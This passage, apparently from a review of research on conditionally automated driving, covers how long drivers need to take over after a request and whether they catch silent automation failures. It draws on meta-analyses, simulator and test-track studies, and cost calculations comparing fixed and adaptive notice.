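But accuracy can be misleading when most takeovers are good, because a program that always predicts a good takeover would score well. The F1 score avoids this problem by combining the share of poor takeovers that the program finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an F1 score of only 64% for what appears to be the study by Du and colleagues.

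An earlier predictor by Braunagel and colleagues shows what such figures mean for the decision to ask. It used the time the driver had looked away, the non-driving task and the complexity of the traffic. It flagged 63% of poor takeovers in advance and raised no alarm in 87% of adequate ones. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 takeovers would be poor, and that a poor takeover costs 100 and the car's own stop costs 5, as in the worked example:

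| | Predictor raises an alarm, so the car stops | Predictor raises no alarm, so the car asks |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover would be poor | 63 | 37 |
| Takeover would be adequate | 117 | 783 |

The car stops 180 times, mostly unnecessarily, and 37 of the 820 drivers it asks to take over do so badly. With a penalty of 5 per stop and 100 per poor takeover, the total is 180 × 5 + 37 × 100 = 4,600, only 8% less than the 5,000 for stopping every time. Most of the 4,600 comes from the 37 poor takeovers that the predictor misses.

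A car could also learn about its driver over a longer period. *Once a driver, always a driver* (De Winter, Verschoor and colleagues, 2024) compared how 38 Porsche employees drove by hand with how they later took over from automation. In the manual sessions, the researchers measured how closely participants followed other cars and how quickly they changed lanes. In the automated session, participants watched a comedy series at 130 km/h until the car asked them to take over before roadworks. Their manual following distance and lane-change speed predicted how they behaved after the request, even when the researchers adjusted for driving experience.

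The car can make this kind of prediction long before it asks the driver to take over, and it doesn't need a camera on the driver's face. The prediction is better suited to how someone will steer and brake than to whether they are ready now, since a driver who usually reacts quickly may be half asleep. Personal traits can also mislead. Körber and colleagues found that people who did badly on a multitasking test took longer to resume control, while basic reaction time was a poor predictor of that delay. In a small experiment by Chen and colleagues, the drivers who were most aggressive in manual driving braked less severely after a takeover, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

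### Watching the first seconds after a takeover

Sun and colleagues predict trouble after the driver has taken control. Their model simulates a driver with limited perception and reactions. It misjudges the distance to other vehicles by a random amount, whose standard deviation grows with the true distance r up to a cap:

σ(r) = min( √(σ₀² + (kr)²), σ_max )

The simulated driver also gives extra weight to objects that are rapidly growing in view, and acts after a delay. These limits vary from person to person and from moment to moment, so the program estimates them during the takeover. It keeps 20 candidate sets of values, simulates the last half-second of driving with each, and gives more weight to the sets that reproduce what the driver did. It then simulates the next 3 seconds using the weighted average of the sets, and flags the takeover if the simulation predicts a collision.

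To test it, the researchers recorded 41 people from a local university, with an average age of 23, in a simulator with a full-size car cockpit surrounded by projected traffic. Each made 32 takeovers at 100 km/h, with 4 to 10 seconds' notice of roadworks. Before taking over, participants were watching the road, watching a video, playing a phone game or reading. About 350 of the 1,312 takeovers must have ended in a collision, based on the share of collisions the researchers report having sampled.

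Across 200 of those collisions, the model warned at least half a second ahead in 89.5% and at least 2 seconds ahead in 58.5%. For a similar model without human limits, the figures were 41.5% and 0%. For a method that assumed every vehicle kept its speed and direction, they were 22% and 15%.

The test included only takeovers that ended in collisions, so it can't show how often the model would raise a false alarm. A program that flagged every takeover would have scored 100%. Sun and colleagues also found that rises in the estimated perceptual error usually coincided with unusual eye movements, but they counted any overlap as a match and classed a large share of eye movements as unusual.

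The model needs to observe half a second of the driver's steering and braking, so the car can't use it to decide whether to ask the driver to take over. The car could use it to determine when to take back control after a bad decision. With 2 seconds' warning, automatic braking at 8 m/s² could slow the car by 58 km/h.

### Learning when to switch

A car could also learn from experience whether the person or the machine does better in each situation. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, express this as the problem of minimising a total cost over L steps:

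total cost = Σ (road cost + control cost + switching cost)

- The road cost depends on the situation and on the action that the current driver takes in it.
- The control cost depends on who is driving, and can be higher for the human because driving takes effort.
- The switching cost arises whenever control changes hands, which discourages frequent changes.

The algorithm starts with no information about how well the person or the machine drives. It counts what each does in each situation and how the road changes afterwards, and uses these counts to estimate a range of plausible probabilities for those actions and changes. Before each drive, it chooses the switching plan that would work best under the most favourable probabilities in that range. If the plan turns out badly, the new data rule out those probabilities.

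The paper measures success by regret, the extra cost compared with a perfect switching plan. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, total regret over T steps grows no faster than L·S·√(A·T), where S is the number of possible situations and A the number of actions. Quadrupling the number of steps doubles this limit, so the limit on average regret per step halves.

The tests used a simulated three-lane road, with 10 steps per drive. The penalty was 10 for hitting another car, 4 for a stone and 2 for grass. The machine had trained on empty roads, while the simulated human chose lanes using noisy estimates of their penalties. Over 20,000 drives, the algorithm learned to give the machine control in light traffic and the human control in heavy traffic. It did about as well as a standard learning method with one human-machine pair, and clearly better with 10 different human drivers, because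 it could reuse what it had learned about the road for all of them.

The mathematical guarantee is of little use at this scale. With about 1,900 situations, three actions and 200,000 steps, it limits regret to about 14.5 million if the constant is 1. Hitting a car at every step would add up to a penalty of only 2 million. The simulated results were far better than the guarantee, but a real road has many more situations to learn.

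The larger problem is that control passes instantly in the model. Each switch carries a penalty, but the new driver acts in the same step, so nobody takes over too late. A more realistic version would keep the machine driving for a random takeover time after each request. Learning would also be dangerous, because measuring how well a person copes would sometimes require handing them control. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues propose trials with real semi-autonomous cars as future work. They also acknowledge that people often change how they drive when control switches, and that their model leaves this out.

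### Slow drivers and overconfident predictions

Takeover times have a long tail, so the average is a poor guide to the drivers most likely to crash. In the invented example, 5% of takeovers take more than 5.5 seconds and 1% take more than 7.7. These slow cases are also the hardest to learn from because they are rare. If the true log standard deviation were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the median would be the same, but the chance of a driver exceeding a 7-second budget would be 6.3% instead of 1.6%. A car that had underestimated the spread would ask the driver to take over in situations where it should stop instead.

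The penalties are just as uncertain. If the penalty for a late takeover is 1,000 instead of 100, the acceptable risk falls to 0.5% and the driver needs 8.7 seconds to react. To verify a 0.5% risk for one driver in one kind of situation, a manufacturer would need hundreds of comparable takeovers. In practice it would have to pool data from many people, which would make the prediction less personal than intended.

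The car's requests can also distort its measurements of the driver. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) describes a car that approaches roadworks and asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead. The driver glances up and says, "I'm ready." The glance may show that the driver has understood the situation, or only that they did as the car asked. A predictor trained on drivers who looked up unprompted could overestimate how much this driver has understood.

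Feng warns of control failures after "confident but incorrect readiness estimates" and recommends testing predictors with new kinds of prompts as well as new drivers. Asking the driver also takes time. In the worked example, a 2-second exchange would leave 5 of the 7 seconds and raise the risk of a late takeover from 1.6% to 7%. Feng presents an argument and did not run an experiment to test it, but the problem affects any car that prompts its driver before judging whether they are ready.

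Finally, the car must determine how much time is left. Liang and colleagues restrict their adaptive budgets to non-urgent situations, because after a sudden cut-in the car has to ask or act immediately. Predictions about the driver also can't help with a hazard the car never detects. The approach therefore works best for motorway exits and roadworks that the car detects from far away, where a generous fixed notice period also works fairly well.

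### Should the car always be its own fallback?

Under the rule, the car stops itself whenever the driver would probably take over too late. A driver may be slow anywhere, so the car must be able to stop safely anywhere it drives itself. That ability would make it a Level 4 car. Some engineers and lawyers, including Bryant Walker Smith, therefore conclude that carmakers should skip Level 3.

John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that the company had abandoned a motorway system that relied on drivers to take over. It did so after filming test users napping, putting on make-up and using their phones while the car travelled at speed.

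In the worked example, if the car can reliably stop safely when the driver fails to respond, the penalty for a late takeover is 5 instead of 100. The expected penalty for asking is then at most 5, and less if there is any chance that the driver responds in time. The car could therefore ask every time without predicting anything. A driver who wanted to continue the journey would take over. If the driver was asleep, the car would stop on the hard shoulder.

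No car can stop equally safely everywhere. In a tunnel, on a blind bend or on a motorway without a hard shoulder, it may have to stop in a live lane. Designers can exclude such places from the operating limits, but the automation then works on fewer roads. A Level 3 car with good driver monitoring might drive itself through some of them only while the driver is attentive, and otherwise ask the driver to take over well beforehand.

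This compromise depends on predictions that are still poor at identifying the drivers who will take over badly. The predictions also matter most in the places where it is most dangerous for the car to stop on its own. If a manufacturer can't show that its predictions are reliable there, it is safer to keep the automation off those roads until the car can manage without the driver.

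## How long drivers need after a request

A fixed notice period works only if nearly every driver is ready before it runs out. If a few drivers in every hundred need much longer, the car must either identify them or be able to stop without their help. Long delays in taking over would also strengthen the case for shared steering where hazards appear suddenly.

### What 129 studies found

The meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covers 129 studies from 2000 to 2018, with 4,556 participants. Many of the studies tested several conditions, such as reading and watching the road. The 520 mean takeover times, one for each condition, averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some of the most extreme means are not much use for an ordinary request. The slowest came from an experiment by Politis and colleagues, in which the request started a 60-second countdown. Near the fast end,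 participants in an experiment by Joost de Winter and others braked for a red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average.

To find out what makes drivers faster or slower, Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. If one group held a tablet and another used the same tablet on a mount, the difference between their means shows what holding it costs. The researchers averaged such differences across experiments and gave every experiment equal weight, whatever its size:

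| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s | Six or more |
| Non-driving task on a handheld device | +1.33 s | Six or more |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | Six or more |
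| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Any request instead of none | −0.58 s | Six or more |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Six or more |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

The effects based on five or fewer studies are less certain. Even if five studies all point the same way, chance alone would produce that result 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

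The researchers then compared conditions across all the studies. This uses far more data, but the studies differ in many ways. For example, a request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster within experiments, but across experiments, conditions with a request averaged 2.75 seconds and those without one averaged 2.40. This is probably because experiments without a request mostly involved Level 2 cars, whose drivers were already watching the road.

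A third analysis combined both kinds of comparison in one statistical model. Its starting point is a Level 3 car that makes an audible request no more than 8 seconds before a collision. The driver is doing a visual task with free hands and needn't consider other traffic. The predicted mean is then 2.15 seconds, and other conditions multiply it:

mean takeover time = 2.15 × 1.26^H × 1.20^V × 1.59^L

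- H is 1 if the driver is holding a device.
- V is 1 if the driver has to take other vehicles into account.
- L is 1 if the situation is not urgent, with at least 15 seconds left or no collision in prospect.

Each is otherwise 0. A driver holding a phone in an urgent situation on an empty road takes 2.7 seconds on average. With all three conditions together, the average is 5.2 seconds.

The model leaves a good deal of variation unexplained, and about 78% of what remains lies between studies rather than between conditions in the same study. Two laboratories that appear to test the same situation can therefore get quite different averages. Zhang and colleagues suggest that speed, signal intensity or driver fatigue may explain some of this variation.

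### Why more notice makes drivers slower

A longer time budget delays drivers as much as a phone in the hand. An earlier review of 25 studies by Eriksson and Stanton also found that drivers took over more slowly when they had more notice. Mean takeover times were 1.14 seconds with 3 seconds' notice, 2.05 with 4, 2.69 with 6 and 3.04 with 7.

Zhang and colleagues explain takeover times with a distinction Heikki Summala drew in research on braking, between how fast people can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with plenty of time may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking over. Takeover time therefore depends on willingness as well as ability. If drivers with plenty of time take 5 seconds on average, that doesn't mean they needed 5 seconds.

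The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A carmaker might give 7 seconds' notice, find that drivers take 3, and conclude that 5 seconds would be enough. Drivers would probably respond faster to the shorter notice, which would seem to confirm the decision, but some would act before they understood the traffic. A car that adapts its notice to the driver has a similar problem, because changing the notice also changes the takeover time being predicted.

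Part of the pattern may come from how researchers measure takeover time. In an experiment with 5 seconds until a collision, nobody can record a takeover time of 8 seconds, and averages usually exclude participants who don't react at all. Short time budgets therefore remove the slowest drivers from the results, which makes the group look quicker than it was.

### What drivers are doing, and how the car asks

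A driver holding a magazine has to put it down before steering. Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, review experiments that separate this physical delay from the mental one. In a study by Marberger on real roads, drivers holding a printed magazine took 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation in non-critical traffic, while those playing Tetris on a mounted screen took 3.5 seconds. Drivers who had turned round to search through a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds.

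The delay from holding a device is smaller in urgent situations. It is also smaller for braking than for steering, since a driver can press a pedal with the device still in one hand. When Zeeb's participants had to steer, they took 2.8 seconds with a handheld tablet and 2.25 seconds with a mounted one. When they had to brake, they took 3.1 seconds with the handheld tablet and 2.9 with the mounted one.

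Looking away from the road delays a takeover less than one might expect. In Marberger's study, drivers playing Tetris looked at the road about 2 seconds later than those listening to an audiobook, but both groups touched the wheel and switched off the automation at about the same time. Mentally demanding tasks have no consistent effect. They can distract a driver from the traffic but also keep a bored driver awake, and in one experiment people on a phone call braked sooner than people with nothing to do.

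A visual signal alone can go unnoticed. Jarosch and colleagues describe an experiment in which people busy with a visual task sometimes noticed a visual-only request late, and the time by which 95% of participants had responded rose from 5.6 to 20.1 seconds. The average difference of 1.41 seconds in the meta-analysis largely obscures delays this long. The United Nations already requires sound or vibration with the visual signal for automated lane keeping. A driver wearing headphones might still miss the sound, but none of the reviewed experiments tested this.

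These findings support fixed notice in one respect, because a carmaker can reduce the differences between drivers instead of predicting them. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever takeovers can be urgent and moving films and messages to a mounted display. This rule would exclude the paper book in the opening example, and the freedom to do such things is part of what buyers of a Level 3 car pay for.

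### Where the reviews disagree

Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis later analysed 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 cars, in work summarised by NRSO, a road-safety observatory at the National Technical University of Athens. They used meta-regression, which treats each study's result as a data point and estimates how it changes with the conditions. Like Zhang and colleagues, they found that requests shorten takeover times and longer time budgets lengthen them, but the sizes of the effects differ greatly. They associate a request with a 64.7% shorter takeover time, whereas the 0.58-second saving in the earlier analysis is about a fifth of the average there. They associate each extra second of notice with a 1.8% longer takeover time, so 5 extra seconds would add only about a quarter of a second to an average of 2.72 seconds.

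The two analyses found opposite effects of traffic. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take longer when they have to consider other vehicles. In a simulator study by Körber and colleagues, reported in the review by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Sekadakis and Yannis instead associate each step towards heavy traffic with a 10.8% shorter time, and suggest that busy roads make drivers more attentive.

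The disagreement may come partly from what researchers count as a takeover. In a simulator study by Li, Xuan and Li (2023), *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, 40 drivers had to avoid a vehicle blocking their lane. They had 3 or 5 seconds' notice, and traffic was either above or below 20 vehicles per kilometre. As heavier traffic and shorter notice made the situation more urgent, drivers pressed the takeover button sooner but took longer to complete the whole process, which ended when they had returned to their lane and switched the automation back on. Traffic could therefore appear to speed drivers up in a study that times only the button press, but to slow them down in one that also times their search for a gap.

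Traffic and notice both contributed to urgency in that comparison, so it can't show the effect of traffic alone. The researchers also deleted the data from any run that ended in a collision, so their results describe only drivers who avoided one. They may have deleted more runs in the heaviest traffic.

The evidence on age is also mixed. Liang and colleagues contrast two experiments. In Körber's, the situation was urgent, and older drivers were about as fast as younger ones, taking 2.41 seconds against 2.58 in light traffic with no other task. In an experiment by Li and others, the situation was not urgent, and among people who had been reading, older drivers took 4.33 seconds and younger drivers took 3.61. If slow reflexes were the main reason for the age difference, it should have been clearest in the urgent situation. The older drivers in Li's experiment may have used more of the time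 available.

Zhang and colleagues found no clear age effect in six experiments, most of which compared people in their teens, twenties or thirties with people in their sixties or seventies. Across all studies, older groups took somewhat longer to take over, but they also tended to drive in more realistic simulators, so the difference may not be due to age. Older drivers may also compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't have to, or by becoming less absorbed in other tasks. Few studies include anyone over 80. Age alone is therefore a poor basis for carmakers to set the notice period.

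Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to examine how takeover time, notice and results depend on one another. They did not re-estimate how much each factor changes takeover time, because earlier meta-analyses had done so. They concluded that no single takeover time fits all situations. This supports adaptive notice, though differences between experiments exaggerate how much individual drivers differ under the same conditions.

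### The slowest drivers

Allowing only the average takeover time would leave many drivers without enough time. Takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers a little faster than the mean and a few much slower. When Eriksson and Stanton tested drivers without time pressure, average times were between 4.5 and 6 seconds, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

Fourteen studies in the meta-analysis gave both a mean and a median, and on average the mean was 12.3% higher. This gap allows a rough estimate of how slow the slowest drivers are. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution, as in the worked example in the previous section, then

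mean / median = exp(σ²/2) = 1.123

so σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is 0.48. The worked example assumed 0.5. Applied to three of the means from the model by Zhang and colleagues, this gives:

| Situation | Mean | One driver in 100 takes longer than | Over 7 s | Over 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, hands free, no traffic to consider | 2.15 s | 5.9 s | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| The same, with a handheld device | 2.71 s | 7.4 s | 1.4% | 0.2% |
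| Not urgent, handheld device, traffic | 5.18 s | 14.1 s | 19% | 5% |

In the urgent case, holding a device adds only about half a second to the mean time, but nearly four times as many drivers take more than 7 seconds. The drivers in the last row are slow partly because their situation isn't urgent. Under Regulation 157, a car could start its minimal risk manoeuvre for 5% of them, although the stronger signal after 4 seconds would probably make some of them respond sooner.

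The table assumes that times are equally skewed in every situation. Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this. Across 397 conditions, the standard deviation of takeover times rose closely with the mean (r = 0.82), so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to widen the gap between fast and slow drivers. But the slowest drivers probably take longer than the formula implies. Drivers who have fallen asleep differ from alert ones in more than speed, and few experiments include them.

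Zhang and colleagues warn that crashes may come from the most extreme delays, such as those beyond the 99.999th percentile, and that their analysis can't determine a safe notice period. Their data are also group averages. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, add that individual times could have been much longer and that the participants knew they were in an experiment. People who come to a laboratory to test an automated car probably expect to take over.

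### Fast takeovers and good ones

A driver can take over quickly but badly. Sekadakis and Yannis found that shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and somewhat more crashes. Quick reactions may not cause the crashes, since drivers react fastest when a collision is close, and crashes are most likely then anyway. Either way, a carmaker shouldn't treat a low average takeover time as proof of safety.

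Drivers can also take over quickly but drive poorly afterward. In an experiment reviewed by Jarosch and colleagues, people who watched a video or read the news on a central display took over as quickly as people with no task, but then steered less well. Measures of takeover quality can also be misleading. Many researchers treat a long minimum time to collision as a sign of a good takeover, but drivers can achieve one by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable and may endanger the car behind.

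Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021), in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*, reviewed 36 simulator papers. All reported takeover times, but only nine reported time to collision and only eight reported crash rates. Simple experiments in basic simulators, with no other task for the driver, produced shorter takeover times and fewer crashes. A carmaker that relied on such experiments would underestimate how long drivers need and how often they crash.

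After the first deliberate input, drivers still have to understand the traffic and steady the car. Situation awareness has three stages: noticing the other vehicles, understanding how they affect one's own plans and anticipating what they will do next. In a study by Lu and colleagues, people watching video clips needed 7 to 12 seconds just to work out where the surrounding cars were, so many drivers who take over after 3 seconds have probably only reached the first stage.

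*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) combined two simulator experiments, in which people took over several times on a city road, to measure when driving became steady again. Speed and weaving settled 8 to 10 seconds after the takeover, or about 11 to 13 seconds after the request, since the takeover itself took an average of 2.72 seconds. The studies it reviewed gave drivers an average of 6 seconds' notice, so a typical participant would have reached the hazard while still driving unsteadily.

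Other measures give longer times:

| How researchers judged that the driver had recovered | Time |
|---|---|
| Speed and weaving settled (Gruden and colleagues) | 8–10 s after the takeover |
| Unsafe driving became much less likely (Riahi Samani and Mishra) | 20 s after the request |
| Drivers said "stable" (Kim and colleagues, three experiments) | 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 s on average |
| Heart rate returned to normal (earlier work by Gruden and others) | Almost 60 s |

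A raised heart rate doesn't prevent someone from driving safely, so the last figure isn't a sensible target for a notice period. However, Gruden and colleagues cite an experiment in which about a quarter of drivers spent more than 10 seconds of each minute outside their lane for over five minutes after taking over. No plausible notice period would cover that, but a car could keep helping with the steering after the takeover. This is a reason to hand over control gradually, even to drivers who respond to the request in time.

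### How the result changes with notice

Liang and colleagues describe the relation between notice and outcome as an inverted U. When the notice is much shorter than the driver's takeover time, the driver overreacts or crashes. The outcome improves as the notice grows past the takeover time and leaves extra time to understand the traffic and complete the manoeuvre. Beyond some point, the outcome slowly gets worse as the notice increases.

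When notice is shorter than at the curve's peak, drivers lack time and safety suffers. Liang and colleagues expect longer notice to keep safety high but make the takeover less efficient and more irritating. A carmaker unsure where the peak lies should therefore err towards longer notice, as long as drivers don't begin to ignore requests that seem to come for no reason. The researchers suggest looking for a range of notice that gives most drivers an acceptable result, rather than a single best value. If that range is wide, one fixed notice period could suit many drivers even though their individual peaks differ.

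The curve is still a hypothesis and has not been quantified. Its shape also depends on how researchers weigh safety against comfort. Researchers who count only collisions might find no decline on the right side of the curve.

### From the simulator to the road

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used real cars. People in a simulator can't get hurt, so they may be in less of a hurry. Zhang and colleagues found no reliable difference between basic and realistic simulators, but they grouped the five real-car studies with the realistic simulators, so the comparison can't show how real roads differ from simulators.

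Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, studied this on a test track. Seventeen Volvo employees aged 29 to 63, none of whom worked as a test driver or on automated driving, followed another car at 60 to 70 km/h. They passed through simulated roadworks, where they had to follow a narrow path between cones, four times: once for practice, once as a manual comparison, and once each after 4.5 and 14 minutes of automated driving. As in the balloon-car experiment, a researcher in the back seat secretly drove during the automated periods. Participants played a game on a mounted tablet until the request to take over came, 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone and 5 to 7 seconds before the cones came into view.

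All the participants switched the automation off well before the cones, and in all but one case they did so within the 6 seconds the display allowed. Nobody crashed. They began steering at about the same time as in their manual drive or earlier, though they drove slightly faster and accelerated a little harder. Simulator experiments had found much larger effects, including late and violent swerves, and in some of them the effects grew with the time spent in automation.

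The track may have produced better results because it was real, but the test there was also easier. In the simulator studies, drivers were typically travelling at more than 100 km/h when they came upon a broken-down car just after the request. On the track, drivers travelled more slowly, could put the game aside before anything happened, and had already driven through the same cones twice. Pipkorn and colleagues say they can't tell whether the realism or the early request made the difference. They also cite a study on public roads in which all drivers were driving steadily within 5 seconds, but no hazard followed the request.

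Companies testing automated cars have reported far more cases. Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds from these, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. They take this as a sign that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

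The kind of driver probably explains more of the difference than the kind of car. Companies generally train their test drivers and pay them to watch for mistakes. These drivers have no other task, are already following the traffic and may have a hand near the wheel. In a simulator experiment by Lin and colleagues, drivers with no other task responded within 0.8 to 1.8 seconds when they had 3 to 5 seconds' notice, so the companies' average is about what one would expect from attentive drivers. Marberger's magazine readers took 5.0 seconds on a real road, well above the simulator average.

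The overall figure also depends heavily on which companies reported the most cases. The overall average was 1.14 seconds and no company's average was below 0.83, so the slowest company can have contributed at most 14% of the takeovers. The four companies may not all have started and stopped the clock at the same moments. Their reports show how quickly an alert professional can take over, which is useful for planning road tests, but a carmaker that used them to decide how much notice to give someone reading a book would give far too little.

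### What would settle the question

Researchers would need records of ordinary owners using Level 3 cars for months on public roads, with each takeover time listed separately. Zhang and colleagues have asked experimenters to publish individual times so that others can study the slowest ones. The records should include drivers who never responded, show what each driver was doing, and use the same definition of a takeover. They should continue until the car is steady again. These data will accumulate slowly because so few Level 3 cars are in use.

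To show with 95% confidence that no more than one driver in 1,000 needs more than 10 seconds to take over, a manufacturer would have to observe about 3,000 takeovers, all within 10 seconds. For one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000. It would also need a separate sample for each important combination of task, traffic and speed, unless it could show that the combination made little difference.

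Researchers would still need experiments to separate the time drivers need from the time they choose to take. Liang and colleagues propose giving people notice that ranges from far too short to far too long. They suggest a realistic simulator because the shortest notice would be dangerous on a road. Researchers could then score each takeover for safety and comfort and fit the inverted U to the scores. Testing each driver with every notice period, in random order, would prevent differences between drivers from being mistaken for effects of notice.

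The choice between fixed and adaptive notice depends on how common very slow drivers are and whether the car can identify them in advance. If they are rare in every situation, a fixed notice of about 10 seconds may be enough, with an automatic stop for the exceptions. If most of them are recognisable in advance, such as drivers who are drowsy or holding something, adaptive notice could give them more time without lengthening the notice for everyone else. But if alert drivers with empty hands are sometimes very slow for no visible reason, neither a longer fixed notice nor better prediction will give all of them enough time, and the car will have to handle those situations without the driver.

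## Whether drivers catch failures that nobody announces

When a car's sensors miss a stationary lorry, the car doesn't ask the driver to take over, so it doesn't matter how much notice its requests usually give. Either the driver notices the lorry in time, or a second system has to brake. People who would let the driver decide when to take over rely on what the driver sees. Supporters of shared steering also rely on what the driver feels through the wheel. Those who want the car to be its own fallback rely on the second system.

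Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, use "silent failure" only for a malfunction. When the car can't detect an obstacle and this is documented in the manual, they treat it as a known limitation. Both count as silent failures here, because in both cases the car carries on towards danger without warning the driver.

### Steering that drifts off course

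In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues tested how people respond when automated steering goes wrong by different amounts. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds, aged 20 to 32, sat in a simulator with their hands loosely on the wheel. The car steered itself at 29 km/h into a bend on a road 3 metres wide. Several seconds into each 15-second drive, the experimenters added a constant error to the steering, and the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

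The time budget was how long the car would take to leave the road if nobody acted. Four budgets, from 2.2 to 9.6 seconds, came up repeatedly. The researchers mixed in 24 other failures, with budgets of up to 19.5 seconds, so that participants couldn't learn a pattern. Each person completed 192 drives. During half of the drives, they also did a mental task in which they listened to a stream of letters, pressed a button at certain ones and kept count.

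Whenever drivers without the mental task took over, the car was still in its lane. Across all the drives, the car left the road only nine times. Mole and colleagues found that the takeover buffer grew steadily with the time budget:

average takeover buffer = 0.33 + 0.36 × time budget

With the mental task, the two numbers fell to 0.23 and 0.35. For the four repeated failures, the model gives these values:

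| Time budget | Average takeover time | Average buffer | Average buffer with mental task | Typical variation within one driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s | 1.0 s | ±0.2 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s | 1.9 s | ±0.4 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s | 2.7 s | ±0.6 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s | 3.6 s | ±0.7 s |

The mental task also weakened drivers' first steering correction by about 12%, even when the buffer was the same. A driver who is thinking about something else may therefore respond a little later and too gently.

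About 61% of the variation in how fast drivers reacted came from the same person reacting differently from one drive to the next, and 35% came from differences between people. Knowing a driver's usual reaction time would therefore leave most of the variation unexplained, which is a problem for cars that try to predict how fast their driver will react.

### Predicted road exits

Mole and colleagues used their model to simulate new drivers on real roads. They considered a car that stops turning in a bend and drives straight on. If the bend has radius R, the lane has width w and the car travels at speed v in the middle of the lane, its centre reaches the lane edge after approximately

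time budget = √(R × w) / v

On a rural road with a bend of 500-metre radius, a lane 3.65 metres wide and a speed of 60 mph, the formula gives 1.6 seconds. On a motorway with a bend of 2,000-metre radius and a speed of 70 mph, it gives 2.7 seconds. The formula treats the car as a point, but the side of a car 1.8 metres wide would reach the edge of the rural lane after 1.1 seconds.

The researchers counted a takeover as unsafe if less than half a second remained. With a time budget of 2 seconds, the model predicted unsafe takeovers in 1.3% of failures without the mental task and 4.4% with it. With budgets above 4 seconds, it predicted about 0.5% and 1.5%, respectively.

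They regard these as best-case figures. The simulated road had no traffic and little to look at, and the steering went wrong in every drive, so participants must soon have expected it. In the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, people's first takeover took about a second longer than their second. When Mole and colleagues added a second to the response, they predicted that more than 75% of failures on the two example roads would end with the car leaving its lane. That prediction shows how little time drivers have to spare, although it assumes that surprise delays everyone equally, which nobody has tested for silent failures.

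### Slow drifts and sharp ones

In this experiment, drivers took longer to respond to a slow drift than to a sharp one, but they still had more time left when they responded. The results therefore don't show that slow drifts are more dangerous in general.

A slow drift can still be more dangerous than a sharp one if something else happens before the driver notices it. Drivers took 5.8 seconds on average to correct the steering after the gentlest of the four repeated failures, compared with 1.1 seconds after the sharpest. If the same times applied at 130 km/h, the car would travel 209 metres before the driver corrected the gentlest failure and 40 metres before the driver corrected the sharpest. During those 209 metres, a lorry might pull alongside and fill the space the driver seemed to have.

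Mole and colleagues think drivers may respond to errors that add up over time, so that a small error has to last longer than a large one before they act. Responses to slow drifts also varied more, so a few came very late. In the model, the predicted share of unsafe takeovers stopped falling once time budgets passed a few seconds, because responses became more varied as budgets grew. The researchers doubt that real responses keep spreading out like this. Their drives ended after 15 seconds, so they couldn't observe the slowest responses.

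### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers who had little reason to expect a failure. In the one described earlier, the vehicle ahead swerved to reveal a dummy car. Some drivers met a garbage bag instead. After half an hour of almost faultless automated driving, the car neither braked for the obstacle nor gave a warning.

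Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. When the swerve happened, the object was about 60 metres away and the car was travelling at up to 70 km/h. A driver braking hard from 70 km/h, at 8 m/s², could have stopped in 24 metres, which left about 1.9 seconds to start braking.

The researchers had tried to prevent this. They had mentioned objects in the lane when briefing drivers on the system's limits, and they reminded drivers whose attention wandered to look ahead. Thirty of the 76 drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Pipkorn and colleagues analysed the videos frame by frame and found that this requirement did not affect how soon drivers responded. In the group without the requirement, some of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel.

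Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they had to act. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected their car to act. It fits this explanation that drivers showed surprise earlier when the object was a car than when it was a bag, but didn't start steering any earlier.

All the drivers who crashed also reported high trust that the car could handle the situation. But they gave this rating just after hitting an obstacle, which may have made them remember trusting the car more than they did.

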